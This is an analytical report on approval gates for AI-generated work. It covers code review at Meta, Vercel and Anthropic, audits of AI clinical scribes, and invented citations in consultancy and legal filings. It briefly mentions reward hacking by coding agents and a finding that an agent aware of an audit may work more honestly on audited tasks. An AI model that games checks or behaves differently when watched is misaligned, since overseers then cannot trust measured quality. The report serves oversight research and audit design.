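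Doubling the sample makes up for a check that misses half of all defects at random, but sampling more items won't reveal a kind of defect that the check can never detect. If 3 percent of outputs have defects that the check can detect and 10 percent have defects that it can't, the estimated defect rate will settle at 3 percent however many items the approver samples.

### Hidden tests and independent checks

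Hiding the tests makes it harder for an agent to write code that satisfies only those tests. But hidden tests can be as incomplete as visible ones. The models in METR's study had access to the code and the issue but not the tests, and maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Hidden tests also lose some of their value with use, since the agent learns a little about their contents from each rejection.

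*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests did very little to improve detection of reward hacking in coding problems, while an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases. This may be partly because an honest mistake can also fail a hidden test. The distinction matters to researchers counting cheating, but an approver wants to reject the code in either case, so hidden tests may be more useful at an approval gate than this result suggests.

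Stricter checks can catch more errors while rejecting few valid programs. When Wu, Wang and Fan made the numerical comparison ten times stricter, the estimated rate of false acceptances for the open-weight models fell from 18.5 to 12 percent, and fewer than 2 percent of the valid programs in the sample failed because of the change. In the example with an answer of 60.0 megawatts, the stricter comparison would reject an AC result of 60.4. But if a program fails to disconnect a line that has no effect on the requested voltage, its answer will match at any level of strictness.

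Checking the method can catch this kind of error but takes more work. The five automatic checks found 129 of the 143 false acceptances, but the engineers had to review 332 flagged programs to confirm them. The researchers therefore recommend using the checks to decide which programs experts should read, not to accept or reject programs automatically.

Checks written by independent experts take even more time. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that measures whether a maintainer would merge a patch. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours writing tasks and grading criteria, or at least 800 hours in total. That may be reasonable for a benchmark that many companies use, or for a type of work that a company repeats thousands of times, but for a single pull request, reading the code would usually be quicker. A faster way to get some independence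 is to have someone write a few tests from the original request before seeing the program, which would probably expose the misunderstanding about business days.

### Using full review to calibrate a gate

All of these remedies depend on somebody guessing what the existing check misses. Reviewers can avoid guessing by fully reviewing a random sample of accepted work. The sample gives a direct estimate of the rate of false acceptances, and the errors found in it show which checks to add.

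Suppose a gate accepts 800 of 1,000 outputs. Reviewers fully review 100 of the accepted outputs, chosen at random, and find 18 defective. They also review 50 of the 200 rejected outputs and find 45 defective. That suggests about 144 defective outputs in the accepted work and about 180 in the rejected work. The gate therefore catches about 56 percent of the defective outputs (180 of 324) and rejects about 20 sound ones. With a sample of 100, the estimate of 144 is rough, and the true number could easily be anywhere from 90 to 210.

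It is worth reviewing some rejected work too, because checks can reject correct work. Wu, Wang and Fan examined 100 programs that ran but gave a number that didn't match the expected answer. Eight did the right analysis but presented the answer badly, three had unclear tasks, and the other 89 were wrong.

The sample also has to include work that looks safe. If the engineers had reviewed only the flagged programs, they would have missed 14 false acceptances. Reviewing all 278 unflagged programs to find them was a lot of work, but a random sample of 50 would have had about a 94 percent chance of including at least one.

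A full review takes the investment fund 33 hours per report. Fully reviewing one approved report in ten would add an average of 3.3 hours to the nearly six that a person already spends on each report, which is still far less than fully reviewing every report. But a fund that buys only a few companies a year will take a long time to learn how often wrong reports pass its gate, while a software team that merges hundreds of changes a week could get a usable estimate within a month.

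The reviewers need to start from the original request and sources, since rerunning the gate's comparison would repeat its mistakes. They shouldn't know which items the gate accepted. The sample should also include some work of known quality, as METR's did with human patches, to show how strict the reviewers are. It's safer to choose the sample after the work is finished because, if peralice's result holds more widely, an agent that knows a task is part of an audit may do that task more honestly than the rest.

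## Company data: code accepted without a human reader

Several software companies already deploy code that no human has read, and they have published figures on the results. The figures cover far more real work than any experiment. But the companies decide which changes go unread, and they pick safe ones, so a low failure rate may only show that they picked well.

They do this because people can't keep up with the volume of code. The increases in the size and number of changes at Meta, described earlier, multiply to about three times as much code per developer in a year. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the growth to AI agents and found thousands of changes waiting for review in some large groups. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that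 this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

### How Meta's RADAR accepts a change

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) is Meta's system for approving code changes without a human reviewer. A change that fails at any stage goes to a person.

1. **Source.** RADAR first sorts changes by what produced them. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit throughout the codebase. If a codemod follows fixed rules, people vet it once and RADAR accepts its edits without an AI review of each one. If a language model writes the edits, each one goes through the later stages. Other changes come from runbooks, prepared prompts that tell an AI agent how to do one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. Changes written by people take a separate path.
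2. **Eligibility.** A runbook needs the clean 60-day record mentioned earlier, few rejections by human reviewers, and enough accepted changes to judge it by. A human author needs a suitable role and an on-call rotation. RADAR excludes open-source code and code covered by American rules on financial reporting.
3. **Risk score.** Meta's machine-learning model, described earlier, ranks changes by risk. The safest 50 percent can continue if they come from a trusted runbook, and the safest 20 percent if they come from other AI sources. For human authors, the default is the safest 5 percent.
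4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and looks for warning signs such as logic errors and security holes. It can accept a change only if every edit belongs to a list of safe kinds, such as formatting or extra tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. **Tests.** Automatic checks have to give acceptable results before the change goes in.
6. **Volume caps.** Each runbook has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, so one bad prompt can't flood the codebase.
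7. **Delay.** Automated changes wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

A person whose change passes the initial checks can ship it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. A stricter set of checks then determines whether the later review can be dropped too.

The risk threshold is ten times stricter for people than for trusted runbooks because a runbook repeats one narrow job, while a human author could be changing almost anything.

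The stages are also adjustable. One part of Meta relaxed the risk threshold for automated changes until it had practically no effect and relied on the AI reviewer instead. Automated changes there therefore go through fewer independent checks than the full list suggests.

### Selection in Meta's results

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed (Meta's word for merged) 331,720 of them. According to Adams and colleagues, the revert rate for changes that RADAR reviewed is a third of the rate for other changes, and the production incident rate is a fiftieth.

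The numbers are too large for chance to explain the differences, but selection can explain them. In the earlier example of Meta's risk model, the flagged tenth of changes includes 60 percent of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. That gap would exist even if people reviewed every change the same way. RADAR usually selects more strictly than this, and it also uses an AI reviewer and a track record.

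The ratio could even hide serious harm. Suppose 100,000 low-risk changes would cause two incidents with human review and four without it, while 100,000 riskier changes cause 200 despite review. Skipping review doubles the incidents from the low-risk changes, but their incident rate is still one-fiftieth that of the riskier changes.

Meta also selects runbooks by their track record. It admits a runbook only if people have rarely reverted its changes, and it blocks some runbooks after they cause incidents. A low revert rate among admitted runbooks therefore partly reflects how Meta selected them.

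The ratios don't isolate code that no human read, either. Meta calculated them over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 it didn't land. Many of those presumably went to human reviewers, and colleagues reviewed some of the landed changes afterwards.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this didn't make the system less safe. As evidence they give the same overall ratios, without separate rates for before and after, so reverts could have risen without showing up in these figures. The efficiency claim has the same problem, because they report that RADAR now approves 60 percent of changes but not what share it approved before.

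The most relevant evidence from Adams and colleagues is a footnote that addresses what would have happened with human review. Experts examined every production incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. But Adams and colleagues don't give the number of incidents, and it is hard to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed. They acknowledge that engineers sometimes fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

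The reported reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change with RADAR cannot be right, because no time can fall by more than 100 percent. The reduction is about 77 percent if changes reviewed by people took 330 percent longer, or about 70 percent if they took 3.3 times as long. The changes reviewed by people were also harder, so they would probably have taken longer under any system.

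### Vercel's trial

Vercel hosts websites and web applications. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a language model that reads each pull request in the company's largest codebase and labels it high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, security or infrastructure are high risk and need a person's approval. Low-risk changes, such as styling, documentation and tests, can merge without human review.

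Two rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and some parts of the codebase have designated owners who must approve any change. The model has to quote lines from the code before it labels a change, and it defaults to low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. That works well for a change of colour but may work badly for omissions, because a missing permission check leaves no line to quote.

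The classifier labels 92 percent of security changes and 93 percent of data-integrity changes as high risk. The other 7 or 8 percent could merge without a human reading them unless one of the fixed rules stops them.

Vercel introduced the system in stages. At first the model only recorded its labels, while staff spent about three weeks improving its instructions. Engineers could then see the labels and report mistakes. After that, low-risk changes started to merge without review. The company had planned to stop if reverts or rollbacks tripled, or if engineers came to oppose the system.

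The revert limit was generous, at three times the usual rate of 1.7 percent, or 5.1 percent. If the limit applied to the whole codebase, and 58 percent of changes went unreviewed, the revert rate among unreviewed changes would have had to rise by almost six percentage points to end the trial.

In the event, engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and two of the 513 that people reviewed. Vercel gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent for the unreviewed group, using a method called the Wilson interval. When nothing has gone wrong in $n$ cases, the bound is

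$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With $n = 671$, this gives 3.84/674.84, or 0.57 percent, so Vercel's figure is right. (The rule for clean samples used earlier gives 0.45 percent, because it sets only an upper limit.)

The bound is well below the 1 percent that Vercel considered safe. But it applies to the revert rate without review and doesn't show how much skipping review increases reverts. That increase depends on the difference between the groups.

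With only two reverts, the difference tells us very little. Suppose review made no difference and the two reverts fell at random among the 1,184 changes. The chance that both would land in the reviewed group is

$$\frac{513}{1184} \times \frac{512}{1183} \approx 0.19$$

A result this lopsided would occur almost one time in five. Even if skipping review doubled the revert rate, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 8 percent of the time, so the trial can't rule out a doubling by the usual 5 percent standard.

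Vercel's control group is the 513 low-risk changes (43 percent of the total) that got a review although the rules didn't require one. Nobody assigned changes to this group, so they may have differed from the unreviewed ones to begin with. An author is more likely to ask for a second opinion when something feels wrong, which would make the reviewed changes riskier. In that case, review could have prevented several reverts and the two groups would still have similar revert rates. The bias could also run the other way if careful authors ask for more reviews. Vercel mentions that some teams like reviewing as a way to collaborate and share knowledge.

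Changes that skipped review merged in a median of half an hour, compared with 2.3 hours for reviewed changes, but some of the reviewed changes may have taken longer because they were harder.

Revert counts leave out some defects, because a revert happens only when somebody notices a defect and decides to undo the whole change. Engineers often write a small fix instead, and a slow page or a confusing function may never bother anyone enough to prompt a revert. Fewer people know what unread code was supposed to do, so its defects may also take longer to notice.

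Reviewers asked for changes on 0.9 percent of low-risk pull requests. At that rate, they would have asked for changes on about six of the 671 accepted without a human reader, none of which was reverted. The problems in those six may have been minor, but they would not show up in a count of reverts.

One rollback during the trial involved an incident, caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change high risk, and a person reviewed and approved it. Routing a change to a person therefore doesn't guarantee that its defects will be caught. This case is weak evidence against human review, though, because the dangerous changes that reviewers stopped never became incidents for Vercel to count.

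Vercel calls its old mandatory review "theater" because 52 percent of reviews produced nothing and reviewers approved 18 percent of changes in under five minutes. That probably describes some of the reviews, but a reviewer who carefully reads a sound change also has nothing to write, and most of these changes were sound.

The stronger argument is that reviewers now have more time for risky changes. Their workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 percent. If that increase came from closer reading, it could easily outweigh a few extra defects in styling changes. But the increase may also have come from the warning that Vercel's system now posts on each high-risk change, or from a different mix of changes.

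Before-and-after figures like these can mislead. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after AI agents arrived. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the shift to wider changes in how people develop software rather than to the agents.

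Revert rates also depend on which agent wrote the code and what people asked it to do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents and finds that the odds of a revert range from half to 1.31 times the odds for changes written by people. This may be partly because people give agents small, well-specified tasks. Claude Code's pull requests were also about eight times the median size of the others, which makes them hard to compare directly.

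### Which changes Anthropic still gives to people

Anthropic increasingly accepts code that no person has read, and its choice of which code depends more on the area of the codebase than on a score for each change. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, asked two members of that team, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, whether a person reviews every line of production code. Wu replied that a designated owner reviews all changes to the most critical parts, such as the core of Claude Code, while Claude increasingly reviews changes to the outer layers without a person. Shihipar gave the example of the system prompt, the product's standing instructions to the model, where an owner has to approve changes.

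Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) lists other work that still needs people. Lawyers decide how much legal risk to accept. Specialists review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, where a system receives data or requests that may be unsafe. Product managers and designers judge whether a feature makes sense for users. Claude handles style, tests and most bug-finding.

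According to Wu, the transition took more than six months. At first, people reviewed every change. When the automated reviewer was catching every issue in changes to certain files, the team stopped requiring a person to review them. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to a set of test cases, and later versions of the reviewer have to keep catching it.

This order is sensible because the team compares the two kinds of review before dropping one. How much the comparison proves depends on how many issues there were. If people found 30 issues in a set of files and the AI reviewer caught all 30, the AI reviewer could still be missing almost 10 percent of such issues, by the usual calculation for a sample with no misses. It could also be missing any number of issues that the human reviewers missed. Once people stop reading those files, new test cases come only from defects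 that somebody notices in use.

Anthropic looked back at incidents on claude.ai and estimated that Claude would have stopped about one in three of the bugs responsible if it had reviewed every change. Those bugs had already escaped the checks in place at the time, so this is a good result and a strong reason to add automated review.

Anthropic's analysis of past incidents provides little evidence about the effect of removing human reviewers. Suppose the existing checks, including human reviewers, stopped 90 of 100 bugs, and the other ten caused incidents. Adding an AI reviewer that catches a third of the bugs that escape would prevent about three of those incidents. If the AI replaced all the existing checks and caught a third of all 100 bugs, about 67 would escape instead of ten. The AI may catch a much larger share of the 90, many of which were probably easier to find, but an analysis of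 past incidents can't measure that. Anthropic also didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

Anthropic's advice to its customers is more cautious than its own practice. In Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a code owner must approve a change, because the AI reviewer's findings neither approve nor block it by themselves. The agent that wrote the code cannot approve it. However, a summary table in the playbook reserves human review for regulated and critical code, which is closer to what the Claude Code team does, so a customer could read the playbook as support for either policy.

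### Firms where people kept reviewing

Most firms still use human reviewers, and their results give some idea of what review was doing. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, including code changes, tasks and calendar events. Because firms adopted AI agents at different times, they could compare the change in each outcome at firms that had adopted agents with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet. This comparison works if outcomes in both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths.

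Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the version of November 14, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. It gives these estimates of what happened after a firm adopted agents:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
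| Finished tasks | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The August version, with data up to March, had estimated smaller increases of 30 percent in lines of code and 23 percent in pull requests, and found no significant increase in finished tasks. In both versions, much of the extra code didn't turn into finished work, and Chen and Stratton identify code review as the bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, likewise found that the gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing it, which fits the idea that human work delays the rest.

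Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to large volumes of AI code by rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim after reading the study. Reviewers at these firms were writing almost 90 percent more comments in total, because there were more pull requests and more comments on each. Woodruff concludes that review works as a safeguard under heavy load, and that the gap between code written and work finished comes from reviewers catching problems and sending the code back.

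That is plausible, but some of the gap could be changes waiting in a queue, or code that nobody needed. More comments could also mean that AI code is harder to follow, even if reviewers find no more defects. Woodruff notes that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor measure of outages, on which the study has no data.

The study compares firms with and without agents, so it doesn't show what would have happened without review. Firms want to know because faster review could raise output much further. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as much as coding.

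More code can also mean more incidents, even when people stay in the process. At the software company Honeycomb, merged changes rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level, and even the changes an AI agent writes by itself go through a review loop. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second.

If incidents had grown in line with changes, there would have been about 46 in the second quarter, and the difference between that and the actual 53 could easily be chance. So each change was probably about as safe as before, but there were many more of them. Honeycomb acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of AI from that of reorganisations and new staff without a controlled experiment. For a company using an approval gate, the example is a reason to track the total number of escaped defects as well as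 the rate. A company that triples its output has to cut its escaped-defect rate by two-thirds to keep the total the same.

### A randomized trial of skipping review

Companies could find out what human review adds by choosing at random which changes get reviewed. Meta and Vercel already have most of what they would need, because their systems identify changes that could be accepted without a human reading them.

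After a change passed every automatic check, a program would randomly assign it either to required human review or to merging without review. Because the assignment comes last, neither the author's doubts nor the risk score could influence it, and the two groups would differ only by chance.

Some authors in the unreviewed group would still ask a colleague to review their changes. The analysis should keep those changes in the group the program assigned them to, because moving them would bring back the selection bias that spoils Vercel's comparison. For the same reason, it should count changes that a reviewer stops altogether as part of the reviewed group, with no escaped defects.

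Some weeks later, auditors would examine a random sample from each group. They would see the original request and the accepted code, but not the review comments or which group the code came from. They would look for any defect, including those that had not caused problems.

The audit matters because reverts are too rare to show a difference between the groups in a small trial. If 0.4 percent of reviewed changes end in a revert, as at Vercel, a trial would need about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. If auditors instead found a defect in 5 percent of reviewed changes and 10 percent of unreviewed ones, about 430 changes in each group would be enough. Vercel's trial had 1,184 low-risk changes in total, enough to detect that difference if Vercel had assigned them at random and audited most of them. Auditing 860 changes at half an hour each would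 take 430 hours.

A small trial will nearly always show no clear difference in defects between reviewed and unreviewed code, so a company that wants to stop reviewing needs stronger evidence. It should decide in advance how many extra defects it would accept. To show that skipping review adds no more than two percentage points to a defect rate of 5 percent, it would need about 1,500 audited changes in each group.

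Differences in serious incident rates are harder to detect. If one reviewed change in 10,000 causes a serious incident, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 235,000 changes in each group. The two groups together would need more changes than RADAR has landed so far. Only a few companies could run a trial that large, and the others would have to judge the risk of serious incidents from the kinds of defects the auditors find.

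Even with random assignment, reviewers who know about the trial may read more carefully than usual. Letting half the changes skip review also shortens the reviewers' queue, which could improve the reviews they still do. A company could measure that benefit by assigning whole teams to one policy or the other for a few weeks at a time, although it would need many teams.

Meta could audit a few hundred changes just inside its risk-score threshold and a few hundred just outside it. Because the score is continuous, the two groups would be almost equally risky, but only changes inside the threshold can skip review. Comparing them would be much fairer than comparing RADAR's changes with all others, and it wouldn't require a new trial.

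Any answer would apply to the models, classifier and kind of work in the trial, all of which may change within a few months. A company could continue the comparison indefinitely by sending a random 5 percent of eligible changes to a reviewer. At Vercel's volume of about 400 pull requests a week, that would mean roughly 12 reviews a week.

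## Audits and failures in medicine, law and finance

A software company can usually undo a bad change, but a wrong allergy in a medical record or an invented case in a court filing can do harm before anyone corrects it. In medicine, law and finance, a professional therefore signs the work and takes responsibility for it, even when an AI system wrote it. That signature is an approval gate, and recent audits and public failures give some idea of how much professionals check before they sign.

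### Errors in AI-written clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record, which the clinician should read before signing. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. One product wrote two notes per consultation, and the three produced 565 notes altogether. None of the consultations involved real patients; 57 were recordings of British GPs with actors, 45 were simulated American appointments and 40 were scenarios that the researchers wrote.

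An AI model searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to examine. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and were told to reject an error if they could defend the note at all. A third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 confirmed errors, or about 265 after grouping repeats. Of the notes, 177 (31 percent) had at least one confirmed error.

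One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. Two of the products described physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls. About a fifth of the confirmed errors were invented names, sexes or dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided. Excluding those errors, 25 percent of notes had an error.

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on the reviewer. For 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, they changed only the instruction given to one of the two models. The model now had to confirm an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

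| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Reject if the note is defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model | Reject if the note is defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | Reject if the note is defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model | Confirm if a reviewer would want a correction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

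If a defect is anything the owner of the work would send back, the last row is the closest measure of defects, and nearly every note had at least one.

Nobody knows which figure is right. Two doctors, one of them an author of the study, judged samples of the possible errors without knowing the panel's decisions. In these samples, they accepted as real 32 of the 33 errors the panel had confirmed, but also all 13 it had rejected. Either the strict panel rejected many real errors, or doctors tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

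An acceptance threshold therefore means little until someone defines an error. Suppose a hospital will use a scribe only if at most 40 percent of its notes contain an error. These 115 notes would pass if the first model reviewed them and fail if the second did, even with the same instruction. With the other instruction, they would fail by a wide margin.

A larger sample wouldn't help much, because checking only 115 notes gave a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, while changing the instruction moved the result by 69 points. The change also shrank the gap between the best and worst scribes' shares of possible errors confirmed from 4.5-fold to 1.2-fold, and two of the three products swapped ranks.

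A hospital should therefore keep the reviewer's instructions and the threshold fixed, and the instructions should include examples of what counts as an error. If the hospital switches to a new reviewing model, it should first have that model review some of the old notes. Otherwise it can't tell whether the scribe got worse or the reviewer got stricter.

Two thresholds for counting errors may also be useful. Of the 617 errors that survived the strict panel, 476 were rated on a severity rubric as likely to affect treatment or safety. The strict count is therefore more useful for deciding whether a scribe is safe enough to use, while the looser count is better for estimating how much correcting the clinicians will have to do.

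### Errors of omission

Under the strict instruction, the panel confirmed 25 percent of possible fabrications but only 6 percent of possible omissions, since a reviewer can often argue that a note didn't need a particular fact. Omissions made up 23 percent of the confirmed errors, compared with 54 to 86 percent in earlier audits by human reviewers.

Source checks also miss omissions, as with the fund's report. If a note leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, every sentence in it can still match the recording.

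Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well AI reviewers notice missing information. They made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. The flawed note either omitted a fact from the consultation or contained an added or altered one. The reviewers scored each note against the transcript.

Eight versions of the AI reviewer gave the lower score to the note with added or altered content in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was only 50 to 63 percent, and guessing would give 50. In real use, a reviewer sees one note at a time, which is harder. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict that covered missing information, a reviewer flagged 40 percent of the notes with an omission and 32 percent of the complete ones. Asking eight times and combining the answers made little difference.

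It helped to have the AI read the source transcript first and list the facts it established, then look for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 25 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3 percent of complete notes. Another version, which used a single call and cost about a tenth as much, caught 37 percent and wrongly flagged 6 percent. Both missed omissions when the fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

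Even the improved checks miss most omissions. In the census of commercial scribes, 15 percent of notes had a confirmed omission. If the cheaper method worked equally well on these notes, about 11 percent of those it passed would still have one. It may do worse, because Fox and colleagues found that the cutoffs set on their test notes didn't carry over to the commercial ones. But the eight basic reviewers were run without extended reasoning, and newer models that use it may do better.

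The choice of source also matters. Researchers often treat the clinician-written notes in test collections of consultations as the right answer. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of these notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was seven per note in one collection and 11 in the other, where missing facts were the most common problem. A reviewer who checked an AI note against one of these notes could mark correct details as errors and would miss an allergy that both notes left out.

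### The cost of checking in a regulated firm

Financial firms often try an AI tool, like the results and then never adopt it. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) argues that this happens because a trial shows whether a tool can be right, while the firm also needs to know how much of its output people will have to check.

Ahuja tested six kinds of document work, such as extracting the terms of a fund, screening names against a list and reconciling account balances. Four AI models did each task in three setups, which gave 72 combinations, and each combination ran three times. To pass as a demonstration, a combination only had to get one case right once, and 57 did. To be ready for real use, it had to meet four conditions:

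- **Accuracy.** At least 99 percent of its answers are right, across all cases and runs.
- **Reproducibility.** The same input gives the same output every time.
- **Groundedness.** At least 95 percent of the passages it cites occur in the source document.
- **Detectability.** It is usually more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If you pick one of each at random, the right answer should have the higher confidence at least 70 percent of the time.

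Only 32 of the 57 met all the conditions that applied to them. These conditions do not rule out a tool that gives the same wrong answer every time, or one that cites a real passage unrelated to its answer.

Ahuja measures the review burden as the share of answers a person has to read so that no more than 1 percent of all answers stay wrong. The person starts with the answers in which the tool is least confident and stops at a cutoff. Ahuja set the cutoff on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, just as a firm would have to apply its cutoff to new work.

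| Setup | Answers a person reads | Combinations that stayed within the 1 percent limit | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool only does the task | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Tool also cites sources and states its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Tool then rechecks its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Citations and confidence ratings halve the reading and take only two extra seconds, but reading less carries some risk. Ahuja describes the self-checking setup as the only one that exceeded the 1 percent limit, although the setup without self-checking also exceeded it in three of 20 combinations. Even if people had known exactly where the errors were, they would have needed to read 47 percent of the self-checking tool's answers, so reading 44 percent was probably too little.

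The 100 percent figure for the plain tool follows from the method, since a reviewer can't sort answers by confidence if the tool doesn't report it. A real firm could sort by task instead. Every model extracted fixed fields without a mistake, but only 80 percent of answers were right when the models reconciled balances. The firm could therefore sample the extractions and read all the reconciliations.

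Ahuja concludes that the burden of checking limits deployment more than the frequency of errors does. The test results only partly support this. Of the 25 combinations that passed the demonstration but failed the stricter test, 22 failed on accuracy. Ahuja acknowledges this and makes the narrower claim that accuracy alone doesn't predict whether a tool is ready.

The economic argument is more convincing. If a person needs 30 minutes to extract the terms of a fund and five to check them, an AI tool saves 25 minutes even when someone checks everything. If deciding how to classify a client takes 30 minutes and checking the decision takes 28, the tool saves only two. Review time limits the savings in the second case, as it did for the experts in the OpenAI study, so a more accurate tool would hardly help.

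Ahuja also found that the answer key put one client in the wrong regulatory category. As a result, two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third appeared perfect because it made the same mistake. Every automatic check passed, and Ahuja noticed the error only because the result looked implausible.

### Three cases of invented citations

In July 2025, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted and published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included a quote from a judge that wasn't in the court order it cited. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. Deloitte gave a partial refund on the \$290,000 contract, according to Fortune (2025), and Accounting Times reports that the company admitted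 using AI.

Searching a library catalogue and reading the court order would have exposed the invented books and the quotation. Emails the department later released suggest why its staff did neither. Three days before the final report was due, the staff sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in 11 footnotes. Someone had therefore tested the links, but only as part of proofreading. The reference to one invented book had no link to test. The department had also given itself only until the next day to send further feedback.

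When a journalist asked about the references in August, Deloitte drafted a statement that "the content of each article referenced is accurate". The department eventually checked the references one by one and could not find many of them.

In April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that didn't exist, according to Legal Cheek. The opposing lawyers found the errors, which a check against the Code and any legal database would have shown.

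Sullivan & Cromwell had more safeguards than most firms. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and a separate review covered citations. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner, told the judge that the firm's AI policy "was not followed" in substance and that the citation review had missed the errors. His explanation does not show whether the reviewers looked up the cases or only checked the citations' format.

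A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules after the court discovered AI-invented authorities in a brief they filed in Delaware. One of them, the local counsel, said the filing had arrived at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports \$3,000 sanctions against the other two. Checking the citations in a legal database would again have caught the errors, but the local lawyer seems to have lacked the time.

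In all three cases, someone outside the team that produced the work found the errors, using sources that the team could have consulted too.

### Citations that exist but don't support the claim

An invented citation is the easiest kind of bad citation to catch. The Deloitte report and the bankruptcy motion contained several others:

| Defect | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The work doesn't exist | A book that Deloitte's report attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford | Search a library catalogue |
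| The reference leads to a different work | The number given for the court case *Amato* belongs to an unrelated migration case | Open the reference |
| The work is real but the quotation isn't | Words attributed to the judge in *Amato*, from paragraphs that don't exist | Search the text |
| The work is real but doesn't support the claim | Authorities that the bankruptcy motion misdescribed | Read the work and compare it with the claim |

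A program can do most of the first three checks but is much less reliable on the last. Ahuja's groundedness condition covers only the third.

Replacing a nonexistent source with a real one can hide a claim's lack of support. According to the department's list of references, Deloitte suggested replacing a nonexistent 2012 article about choice and responsibility in social security with a real 2014 article about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office. The new reference would pass a catalogue search, but it was added after the sentence it cites was written, so readers have good reason to check whether it supports that sentence.

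The department's own notes mostly cover whether each work exists and whether its title, author, date and link are right. They also show that reviewers can differ. They mark the same article by Mireille Hildebrandt, cited for the same pages, as "accurate" in one place and "review required" in another.

### What the person who signs has to do

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, American lawyers who sign a court filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. Bankruptcy courts have a similar rule. A lawyer can have colleagues or software do the checking, but remains responsible for the result. Judges have sanctioned lawyers in dozens of cases over AI-written material that the lawyers hadn't fully vetted, according to Carrier Management (2026).

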